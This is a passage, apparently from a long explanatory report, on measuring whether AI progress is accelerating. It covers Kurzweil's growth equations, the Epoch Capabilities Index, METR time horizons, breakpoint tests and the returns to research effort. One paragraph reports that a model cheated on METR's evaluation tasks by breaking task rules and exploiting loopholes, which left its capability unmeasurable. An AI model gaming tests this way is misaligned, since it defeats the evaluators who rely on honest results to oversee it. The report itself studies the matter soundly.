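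Kurzweil would probably have disagreed about "outside". He described the growth of resources as another feedback loop, in which people invest more in computing because it has become more cost-effective. This is a reasonable idea, but his equation does not contain it, since N depends only on the date. If N is instead proportional to, say, W^b, where W is knowledge, the equation becomes dW/dt = kW^(1+b), and W reaches infinity in finite time for any b above zero. Kurzweil considered equations of that type but put them aside, because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because he thought a double exponential matched the historical trends, which were what his equation was supposed to explain.

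His other derivation does without outside resources. It adds a network effect to the feedback:

dW/dt = W + W ln W

Kurzweil called Metcalfe's n² "overstated" and preferred n log n, which Briscoe and colleagues defended a year later. Applied to knowledge, n log n means that each piece becomes somewhat more useful as the total grows. The growth rate is 1 + ln W, which rises as long as knowledge does, so knowledge grows as a double exponential. (Kurzweil's printed solution has the right shape but is too large by a constant factor.) This acceleration comes from inside the loop and is "Type I", which never reaches infinity.

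The two derivations produce the same kind of curve, but if investment stopped growing, acceleration would end in the first and continue in the second. Kurzweil's data on speed per dollar cannot show which is right. He also had no separate measurement of W, and a network formula for telephones or websites is little evidence about how ideas combine. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues more generally that predictions of runaway self-improvement rest on growth assumptions with too little support. That seems a fair criticism of this derivation, which shows that accelerating growth follows from certain assumptions but gives little reason to believe them.

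### In defence of simple curves

Exponential curves can still be very good forecasts. In the Princeton CITP blog post *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Ed Felten pointed out that Moore's law had held for roughly fifty years. At 18 months per doubling, that is 33 doublings, or about a ten-billion-fold improvement. A chip buyer in 1990 could rely on the trend without knowing how many researchers the next doubling would take, as long as the industry kept hiring them.

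Extrapolation becomes unreliable when the underlying conditions change, which can happen suddenly, as Fermi's uranium pile shows. Its neutron level took as long as two minutes to double only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, from the further decay of fission products. Yudkowsky notes that if the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to reach the pile's multiplication factor, 1.0006 new neutrons for each old one, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this from the physics, but somebody who extrapolated the neutron graph while adding uranium would have had no warning.

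Felten saw no theoretical reason for machine intelligence to grow faster than exponentially, and he thought virtually nothing in nature or human affairs did so. Having ruled that out, he considered exponential growth "the obvious hypothesis". He added that it need not amount to an explosion, since a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest also grows exponentially.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano challenged the historical claim in a comment. He wrote that the world economy has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that over longer periods almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially. The population once grew by 0.001 per cent a year, later by 0.01 per cent, then 0.1 and eventually 1 per cent. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot rise for ever, but asked whether they could still rise much further, for instance to 10 or 100 per cent a year. Felten's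 argument works against a literal infinity but does not exclude a long period of acceleration.

In his next post for Princeton CITP, Felten suggested that growth might be slower than exponential. Chess programs had improved in an almost straight line for more than 30 years on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength, although computing power and algorithms had both improved exponentially. He argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, each increase in intelligence speeds up further progress by less than the last, and intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly. He did not know whether machine design works like this, but found it very plausible. The chess record is ambiguous, however, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. A lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds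 by about 1.8 again, so a straight line in Elo is an exponential in odds.

Felten's argument therefore makes constant proportional growth a reasonable forecast, in the absence of other evidence, for a process that has grown that way for decades. A sustained departure from that growth would be worth investigating. But we can't infer from the argument what has kept the growth rate constant so far, or what would happen if AI took over more of the research.

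### What survives of the Alliance's claim

As a theorem, the Alliance's claim is wrong. The Alliance ruled out both factor and power relationships between Moore's law and Metcalfe's law, but a power relationship does accelerate. More importantly, the result depends on where the laws enter the equation. Multiplying two quantities that each follow a fixed schedule only gives another fixed schedule. But the sort of ingredients the Alliance rejected can produce growth that accelerates without outside help if a network term is put into the equation for how fast knowledge grows, as Kurzweil did. Using Metcalfe's square as that term gives dW/dt = W², and W then reaches infinity in finite time.

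The claim still holds as a point about identifying causes. Suppose an organisation closes its C team, the people who improve how it improves. A curve that combines chips and users still gives the same figure for next year, because nothing in it depends on the team. If progress then slows, the curve is wrong, but we cannot tell from it whether losing the team caused the slowdown. Accelerating curves have this problem as much as steady ones.

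## Choosing a capability scale and testing it for acceleration

A capability curve can provide evidence that progress has sped up, but it cannot explain why. That evidence depends on the scale we choose, because the same history can look like steady growth on one scale and acceleration on another.

### How relabelling changes the curve

In 1999 Theo Claasen, the chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors, proposed that a technology's usefulness grows only as the logarithm of its technical performance. By Claasen's law, every doubling of a computer's memory adds the same amount of usefulness. The same progress in computers can therefore be exponential when measured by memory and linear when measured by usefulness.

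Percentages also lose their meaning on a logarithmic scale, because they depend on where the scale starts. Suppose we measure a memory's usefulness by how many doublings it is above 1 megabyte. Then 128 megabytes scores 7 and 16,384 megabytes scores 14, so the larger memory is twice as useful. If we count from 1 kilobyte instead, 128 megabytes scores 17, and a memory twice as useful would need about 17 million megabytes. The difference between 128 and 16,384 megabytes is seven doublings from either starting point. On such a scale we therefore use the gain per year instead of the growth rate, and a rise in the gain per year is an acceleration.

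A test for acceleration works only if equal steps on the scale are equally hard. Suppose the ability of AI models rises steadily and we measure it by the longest task they can do. If each doubling of task length takes 10 per cent less extra ability than the one before, the doublings speed up. When the first takes seven months, the next two take 6.3 and 5.7 months, and the measured length reaches infinity after 70 months, even though the example involves no feedback. The forum post *General capability* argues that every scale for AI capability has some version of this problem, and compares it with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

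### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are useful for only one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. After that, the best models all score near the top. To follow progress for longer, Epoch combines nearly 40 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each AI model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness a. The predicted score is:

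score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Many models have been tested on both an older benchmark and a newer one, so fitting all the capability and difficulty values together puts models from different years on one scale. On any one benchmark, each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, so the ECI is a logarithmic scale, like the Elo ratings of chess programs.

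Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Both numbers are arbitrary, so their ratio doesn't show that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable. In Epoch's data, GPT-5 nano, at 138.8 points, solved 8 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and GPT-5 mini, at 142.0 points, solved 19 per cent. The same 3.2-point gap would make less difference on a benchmark that was easy for both models.

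The scores are estimates, and the early ones are rough. In Epoch's September 2026 data, GPT-4 scores 126.2, with a 90 per cent interval from 120.8 to 130.1. An error of a few points at the start of a trend can noticeably change its slope.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures capability by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may need only minutes for each. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns against reading the horizon as the time an AI agent can work unattended.

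Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR gets the number. The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software. Several engineers attempt each task, typically about four attempts in all, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 per cent of the tasks it had no valid times and used an expert's figure. Each AI model then attempts the tasks repeatedly, and a program scores the results. For each model, METR fits a curve to the probability of success, p, on a task of length t:

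ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The constant α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side is zero, so t = 2^(α/β). Requiring a higher success rate gives a much shorter horizon, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) emphasises. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent and 70 minutes at 80 per cent.

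Hours have a natural zero, so it is meaningful to speak of the horizon doubling, whereas percentage changes in an ECI score are not meaningful in this way. But each doubling may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and estimated the relationship from the data instead. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but climbs fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

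A steadily improving series of models should cross such a flat stretch quickly and then appear to slow down. METR's straight-line assumption partly hides this effect. Nguyen and Fithian's direct estimates of ability, once rescaled, follow almost the same curve as METR's original horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a reasonable record of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

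### Counting the cost of research tasks

Neither scale directly measures usefulness for AI research, which is what matters for the feedback loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a scale that would. It starts with a fixed set of research tasks and a required standard for each, and follows the lowest cost at which anyone can complete them. For a finite list of tasks, his formula amounts to:

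x = sum of w × ln(starting cost / current cost)

Here w is the weight of each task, and the weights add up to one. Suppose two equally weighted tasks each cost $800 at first. If one now costs $100 and the other $400, their costs have fallen eightfold and twofold. The average of the two logarithms is ln 4, or about 1.4, the same as if both costs had fallen fourfold. If x rises by the same amount every year, costs are falling exponentially, and if the yearly rise grows, progress is accelerating.

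Burtsev's scale has two advantages over a benchmark score. It holds the prices of resources constant, so a fall in the price of chips would not count as an improvement in AI. It can also give a starting cost to a task that no AI could do, such as one that used to take a researcher a week. But the lowest cost is hard to find, because a laboratory knows only the cheapest method it has tried. The fixed list of tasks also becomes less useful over time. Once the original tasks cost almost nothing, further savings on them hardly matter to research, and the problems that now hold researchers back may not be on the list. Burtsev calls the scale a local coordinate, suitable for tracking research capability over a limited range.

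### Testing for a bend

The simplest test for acceleration fits one straight line to the best score at each date, then fits two lines that meet at a break, and checks whether the second fit is better by more than its extra flexibility would explain. Epoch AI did this with ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. Of 149 models, 17 set a new record. Epoch tried 5,000 possible dates for the break and chose the one that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

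To account for the extra flexibility of two lines over one, Epoch compared the fits using two standard scores, the AIC and the BIC, which penalise a formula for each parameter it fits. Both favoured two lines, the AIC by a ratio of 13.5 to 1. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the AIC favoured two lines in 90 per cent of cases. The date of the acceleration is much less certain than the acceleration itself, with a 90 per cent interval from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be anything from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

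Seventeen data points are few for a formula with four fitted parameters. The usual small-sample correction to the AIC would reduce the ratio from 13.5 to about 4 or less. Searching thousands of dates for the best break also makes it easier to find one by chance. Epoch's result is decent evidence of a speed-up, but it is far from conclusive.

A single break also treats the speed-up as sudden, but Epoch notes that real accelerations may be more continuous. The table compares the main alternatives when fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon.

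| Curve | What happens to the doubling time |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Stays constant |
| Two straight lines with a break | Drops at the break, then stays constant |
| Quadratic | Keeps falling, but ever more slowly |
| Exponential | Falls by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | Reaches zero on a definite date |

The last three are faster than exponential throughout. A feedback loop strong enough to sustain its own acceleration would produce such a curve, whereas two lines with a break describe a process that speeds up once.

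Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared the predictions of all five curves with those of three others. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked its forecasts for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the exercise. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The first three had accelerated. The best description was one line for ordinary models and a higher one, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But several continuously accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine the exact form of growth.

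WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and laboratories have not focused on these conditions in training. The data also include only about a year of models from before the change, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

### Choosing the window

Anyone who has already seen the data can make an acceleration appear or disappear by choosing where to divide it. In Epoch's September 2026 data, the record score rose from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If we divide the period at GPT-5, in August 2025, the frontier gained 14.8 points a year before and 14.9 after, which is almost no acceleration. If we divide it two months later, at GPT-5 Pro, the gains are 12.8 and 18.2 points a year, an acceleration of more than 40 per cent.

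Epoch fitted a single line to the whole period and found a steady rise of 14 points a year. The 2024 speed-up is therefore fairly well established, but the evidence for a second one among public models since then depends heavily on the dates.

METR's doubling times also vary with the window. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to the enlarged set of tasks and obtained these results:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
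|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Later windows give faster growth, as they would if progress were accelerating, but they also contain fewer models, so one or two unusually good ones at the end have more influence. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that METR may skip some releases, which can shift the apparent date of an advance.

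In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent reduction is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at the recent pace. Spread over two years, it would lengthen an 89-day doubling time by only a few days. Doubling times published since then are mostly near four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's 80 per cent horizon, and Anthropic's figure is also about four months. These are longer than 89 days, but they are based on different models, periods and success rates, so they are not evidence that progress has slowed.

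One safeguard is to choose the cutoff date before looking at the results. *The Customer Is the Builder* fits a trend only to models released before a chosen date and compares the trend's predictions with later models. Another safeguard is to report results for every reasonable time window, including those that don't support the conclusion.

### When models outgrow the tests

The time horizon has become harder to measure as models have improved. METR (2026) acknowledged that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and Nguyen and Fithian put the longest now available at 30 hours. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable and excludes them when it fits its trend. Its chart ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026. Excluding these horizons is sensible, but it also removes the models most likely to reveal an acceleration.

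When METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR (2026) had evaluated with the same software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or exploiting loopholes. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because discarding these attempts removed much of the evidence from the longest tasks. R&D World reported that METR considered none of these figures robust.

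The highest figure is 4.6 doublings above the lowest. At four months per doubling, the choice of scoring rule can shift the estimate by about a year and a half of progress, far more than the March correction did. METR's usual rule allows comparison with earlier models, but it may understate the capability of a model that cheats on tasks it could have completed honestly.

### The latest reading

The newest evidence of acceleration comes from METR staff who worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, with access to data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as earlier progress (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

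Other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The unreleased models also affect the estimate; an earlier Anthropic estimate without the newest of them was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change of pace.

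Anthropic's public models nevertheless show a similar pattern on Epoch's scale. They gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind the best model available at its release, while Fable 5 was itself the best. Some of Anthropic's acceleration may therefore come from catching up with other developers, which would not speed up progress at the frontier as a whole.

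METR lists further reasons for doubt, including that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. Readers cannot assess all of these reasons because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### What could cause a bend

Even a perfectly measured bend could come from outside inputs, such as extra chips and staff, or from a better training method. A better training method seems the most likely explanation for 2024. The ECI bent around the time laboratories began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and to let models use more computation on each problem. The measures that accelerated were mainly those of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

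A new training method can speed up progress for a while even if AI systems do none of the research. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that time horizons grew threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year after the shift to reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. At first, laboratories could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly because it was a small part of their budget. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only about as fast as total computing power.

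A combined trend can bend upward even when none of its components speeds up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share of the total would make the total grow faster even if neither company's growth rate increased. Similarly, if two families of models improve steadily at different rates, a record of the best model at each date bends upward when the faster family overtakes the slower one.

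The curve could also stay straight even if AI helps researchers more each year, because the remaining problems might get harder. Burtsev's model has a threshold above which improvements amplify one another, and Burtsev concludes that rapid growth is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" of having crossed it.

METR examined Anthropic's benchmark scores and its data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR says it is "confident" that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, and guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up.

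## Measuring research effort and its returns

To judge how much of a speed-up comes from extra staff and chips, we have to compare growth in output with growth in effort. A laboratory that tripled its researchers and chips to make its training methods three times as efficient may have to triple both again the next year to keep up the same pace. Chip makers similarly had to keep adding researchers to sustain Moore's law.

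### The Jones model

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model for this comparison in 1995. Applied to AI, it is:

(dA/dt)/A = θR^λ / A^β

The left side is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A. On the right, R is research effort and θ (theta) is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort raises the growth rate only about 1.4 times, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress gets as the field advances. If β is 0.5 and effort stays fixed, the growth rate halves each time A quadruples.

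This is the earlier equation, dA/dt = kA^φ, with θR^λ in place of k and 1 − β in place of φ. Help from AI systems now counts as part of R, so β covers only how hard it is to find the remaining ideas.

Suppose that progress is steady, so the growth rate of A is constant. The right side must then be constant too, which means that R^λ and A^β grow equally fast. R^λ grows λ times as fast as R, and A^β grows β times as fast as A. If g stands for a growth rate, λ × g_R must equal β × g_A, and therefore:

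return to research = λ/β = g_A / g_R

If λ and β are both 0.5, for example, a fourfold rise in A halves the growth rate, and a fourfold rise in effort restores it. Efficiency and effort rise in proportion, so the return is 1. If λ were 1 instead, doubling the effort would be enough, and the return would be 2.

If AI did all the research, and its research effort rose in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, progress would speed up by itself with a return above 1 and slow down with a return below 1. Real AI systems may turn efficiency into effort at a different rate, so the loop calculation has to include that rate.

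Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call dividing the two growth rates the "naive" method. They recommend it only for rough estimates, but there is little data on AI laboratories to support a better method.

### Adding up research effort

Research effort has three main parts: researchers, the experimental compute they use to test ideas, and AI labour, which also runs on chips. These have no common unit. Cunningham and colleagues combine their growth rates, weighting each by its share (S) of research spending:

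g_R = S_researchers × g_researchers + S_experiments × g_experiments + S_AI × g_AI

The weights assume that laboratories spend their money to get the most research effort from their budgets. If an extra dollar of experiments were worth more than an extra dollar of salaries, a laboratory would move money into experiments until the two were equally useful. At that point, 1 per cent more of an input that takes a third of the budget raises effort by a third of 1 per cent. If a laboratory misjudges the value of its inputs, its weights will be misleading.

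No laboratory has published these shares. The nearest substitute is a 2024 estimate by Ben Cottier and colleagues that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If we assign the other two-thirds to experimental compute, and use the estimates that chips grew 3.3-fold a year and laboratory staff two- to threefold, research effort grew 2.8- to 3.2-fold a year. The exact shares have little effect on this result because both inputs grew at similar rates.

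The inputs are less certain. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and the chip figure covers all the world's AI chips, not just those a laboratory uses for experiments. Experiments do take a large share of research compute. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of its products.

AI labour could soon change total research effort a great deal. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI labour had averaged 5 per cent of research spending over that time, research effort would have grown nearly fivefold a year instead of threefold. If it had averaged 0.1 per cent, the difference would have been too small to notice. There are no public data on the real share.

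Another method adjusts the total research budget for changes in input prices. If the budget quadruples while those prices fall by a fifth, it buys five times as much effort. But few laboratories disclose their research spending, and no ready-made price index fits it, since the price of computation falls quickly while wages do not.

### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually calculate it as the progress that growth in training compute does not explain. The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and studied pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They began with an established formula that predicts a model's error from its size, N, and the amount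 of text in its training data, D. Then they added yearly improvements in the use of both:

error = a / (N × e^(nt))^p + b / (D × e^(dt))^q

Here t is the year, and the other letters are constants to fit. If n is 0.5, a model of a given size performs as well as a model 65 per cent larger did a year earlier. Because training compute is proportional to N times D, algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate n + d.

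Ho and colleagues' fit implied that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain a year, often rounded to threefold, with an interval from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Better algorithms and larger training budgets arrived together, so it is hard to separate their effects. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their method counts better training data as better algorithms. Their trend implies a 22,000-fold gain over nine years, but they found no gain of that size in their data.

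Their estimate also leaves out everything after pretraining, such as the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker included the later stages in 2025 and estimated 3.5-fold a year. In February 2026 Anson Ho, first author on the pretraining study, estimated about tenfold a year for all stages. Part of the difference may come from the change to reasoning models, which Ho and Arden Berg judged to be as valuable as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models cost much more to run.

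Estimates for recent years are especially unreliable because the compute used to train models since 2024 is uncertain, and any error in it becomes an error in A. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, and an analyst comparing two models released two years apart estimates the newer model's training compute at a third of its actual value. The analyst will attribute the effect of the missing compute to better algorithms and report growth of 5.2-fold a year.

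### Gains that depend on scale

The calculation also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with and without particular inventions. Most of the inventions improved training efficiency less than twofold. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the improvements overlapped, and together they gave only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for untested inventions, the total stayed below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

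Most of the missing progress seems to come from one invention, the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the LSTM, the older type of neural network it replaced, grows with scale. In these experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend to the large training runs of 2023 and, after adding the other inventions, obtained a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. For someone with a very small computing budget, the gain over the period may have been only 20-fold, which is slower than Moore's law.

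Algorithmic efficiency can therefore appear to grow without any research. Suppose a laboratory keeps using one modern transformer design but trains it with more compute every year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency compared with an LSTM would rise by 63 per cent a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Its efficiency compared with an ordinary transformer would not rise. If research effort also tripled every year, the measured return would be 0.44 on the first comparison and zero on the second. The first comparison counts the effect of purchased compute, an outside input, as research output.

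These multiples are extrapolated from models with no more than 29 million parameters, and they are sensitive to how LSTMs improve with scale. But Cunningham and colleagues accept the general point and illustrate it with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of A and training compute. Once A is larger than training compute, better algorithms do not raise capability without more chips. A feedback loop running on a fixed stock of chips would then stall, however good its researchers were.

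They also suggest a more hopeful interpretation. Laboratories expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work best at large scale. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for different ones, as many academic laboratories already do. The historical record can't show how much they would find, because the leading laboratories have never had to look for such algorithms.

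### The return for AI research

Cunningham and colleagues set both growth rates at threefold a year. The formula needs continuous growth rates, so we take natural logarithms, and the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. This is exactly on the dividing line only because of rounding. With the unrounded 2.7-fold estimate, the return is 0.90, and it ranges from 0.53 to 1.68 across the statistical interval around that estimate alone. The table shows the return under other estimates.

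| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return if effort grows 3-fold a year | Return if effort grows 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold a year (pretraining, Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| 3-fold (pretraining, Ho and colleagues, rounded) | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages, 2025 estimate) | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| 10-fold (all stages, 2026 estimate) | 2.10 | 1.43 |

The choice of definition matters more than refining the arithmetic. The tenfold estimate covers more of what laboratories do, so any effort figure used with it must cover the same things. The three-part formula for effort has no term for data, although laboratories spend substantial sums on data for the later stages of training. The two figures should also come from the same period. Cunningham and colleagues pair a pretraining estimate that ends in 2023 with staff and chip growth from about that time onwards, before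 AI labour was a large input. Pairing a 2026 estimate of efficiency with effort growth from 2023 to 2025 would probably exaggerate the return.

### Returns in other software fields

Other kinds of software have longer records. Erdil and colleagues estimated the return to research in four fields, measuring effort by the number of people publishing papers on each. They had only an average rate of improvement for each field, too little to determine λ and β, so they started with very broad assumptions about both and used the data to narrow them. They also studied Stockfish, a chess program with detailed records.

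| Field | Return from dividing growth rates | Fitted return | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Stockfish | 2.4 | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |

The ranges for the first four fields are 90 per cent intervals, and only the one for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. They also depend on author counts being the right measure of effort. A narrow count, such as the specialists on one problem, often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a small base, and this lowers the estimated return. Author counts also leave out computing power, which may account for some of the progress.

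The economists and forecasters who expect AI to accelerate its own development rely partly on these figures. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that returns to software research could be high enough for progress to speed up once AI can do all AI research. But their argument does not independently confirm these figures. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) says that both it and Davidson's work with Eth "draw heavily" on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, which are probably the ones in the table.

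The central estimates of β are positive in all five fields, so software progress would slow if research effort stayed fixed, even with a return above 1. The acceleration that Eth and Davidson discuss requires AI to supply additional effort.

### When growth is not steady

For Stockfish, dividing efficiency growth by effort growth gave almost three times the fitted return. The program's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year while effort, measured by the number of test games on the project's testing platform, grew by 23 per cent, which gives a return of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues then fitted the whole equation to 255 measurements of playing strength and found a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and a return of 0.83. With those exponents, 23 per cent growth in effort would eventually support only about 19 per cent growth in efficiency. But growth takes more than a decade to settle at that rate, about as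 long as the whole record, so the project never reached the steady growth that the simple formula assumes. Stockfish's efficiency also jumped in 2020, when the programmers added a small neural network.

AI research may now have the opposite problem. If laboratories suddenly add a lot of AI labour, effort rises immediately but progress speeds up only later. The table shows a hypothetical laboratory whose true return is 1, with λ and β both equal to 0.5. Its effort triples every year at first, then starts growing tenfold a year.

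| Year | Growth in effort | Growth in efficiency | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.00 |
| First year after | 10-fold | 4.1-fold | 0.62 |
| Second year after | 10-fold | 6.8-fold | 0.83 |
| Third year after | 10-fold | 8.7-fold | 0.94 |

The return appears to fall by more than a third in the first year, even though research has become no harder. Someone watching for a self-sustaining acceleration would conclude that it had become less likely just as AI began to contribute seriously. Cunningham and colleagues say they don't expect steady growth to last if recursive self-improvement takes off, and they list measuring the return without assuming steady growth as future work.

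In principle, one can fit the whole equation, as Erdil and colleagues did for Stockfish. That requires estimating λ and β separately, which a history of steady growth doesn't allow. When effort and efficiency both grow at constant rates, many pairs of exponents with the right ratio fit equally well. Erdil and colleagues had this problem with American productivity from 1948 to 2014. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together that 66 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for separating the exponents. They could not even rule out that research effort, as measured, had no effect on productivity.

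Sudden changes in effort should allow better estimates of the exponents than decades of smooth growth, provided that laboratories record what they spend on each input. Even then, a laboratory may put more people and chips into a line of research because it already looks promising, and we would wrongly attribute to the extra effort progress that would have happened anyway. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, mainly to learn whether one can replace the other. The same experiment would measure λ directly, although they warn that it would be expensive.

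## Measuring how much AI adds to AI research

Because no laboratory publishes how much it spends on AI labour, researchers have looked for other ways to measure AI's contribution. Some estimate uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' output or speed. With an uplift of 2, a team finishes two months' work in one. Others estimate the automation share, the fraction of research work that AI does or leads.

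Uplift and automation share can differ widely. An engineer who asks an AI system for help all day may work much faster while still leading every project herself, so there is uplift but no AI-led work. If a laboratory let AI lead hundreds of minor experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, and learned little from them, its automation share would rise but its uplift would hardly change.

Test scores can't replace either number. On CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic cites this progress but concedes that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development. Measuring that speedup requires evidence from people at work.

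### Randomised trials

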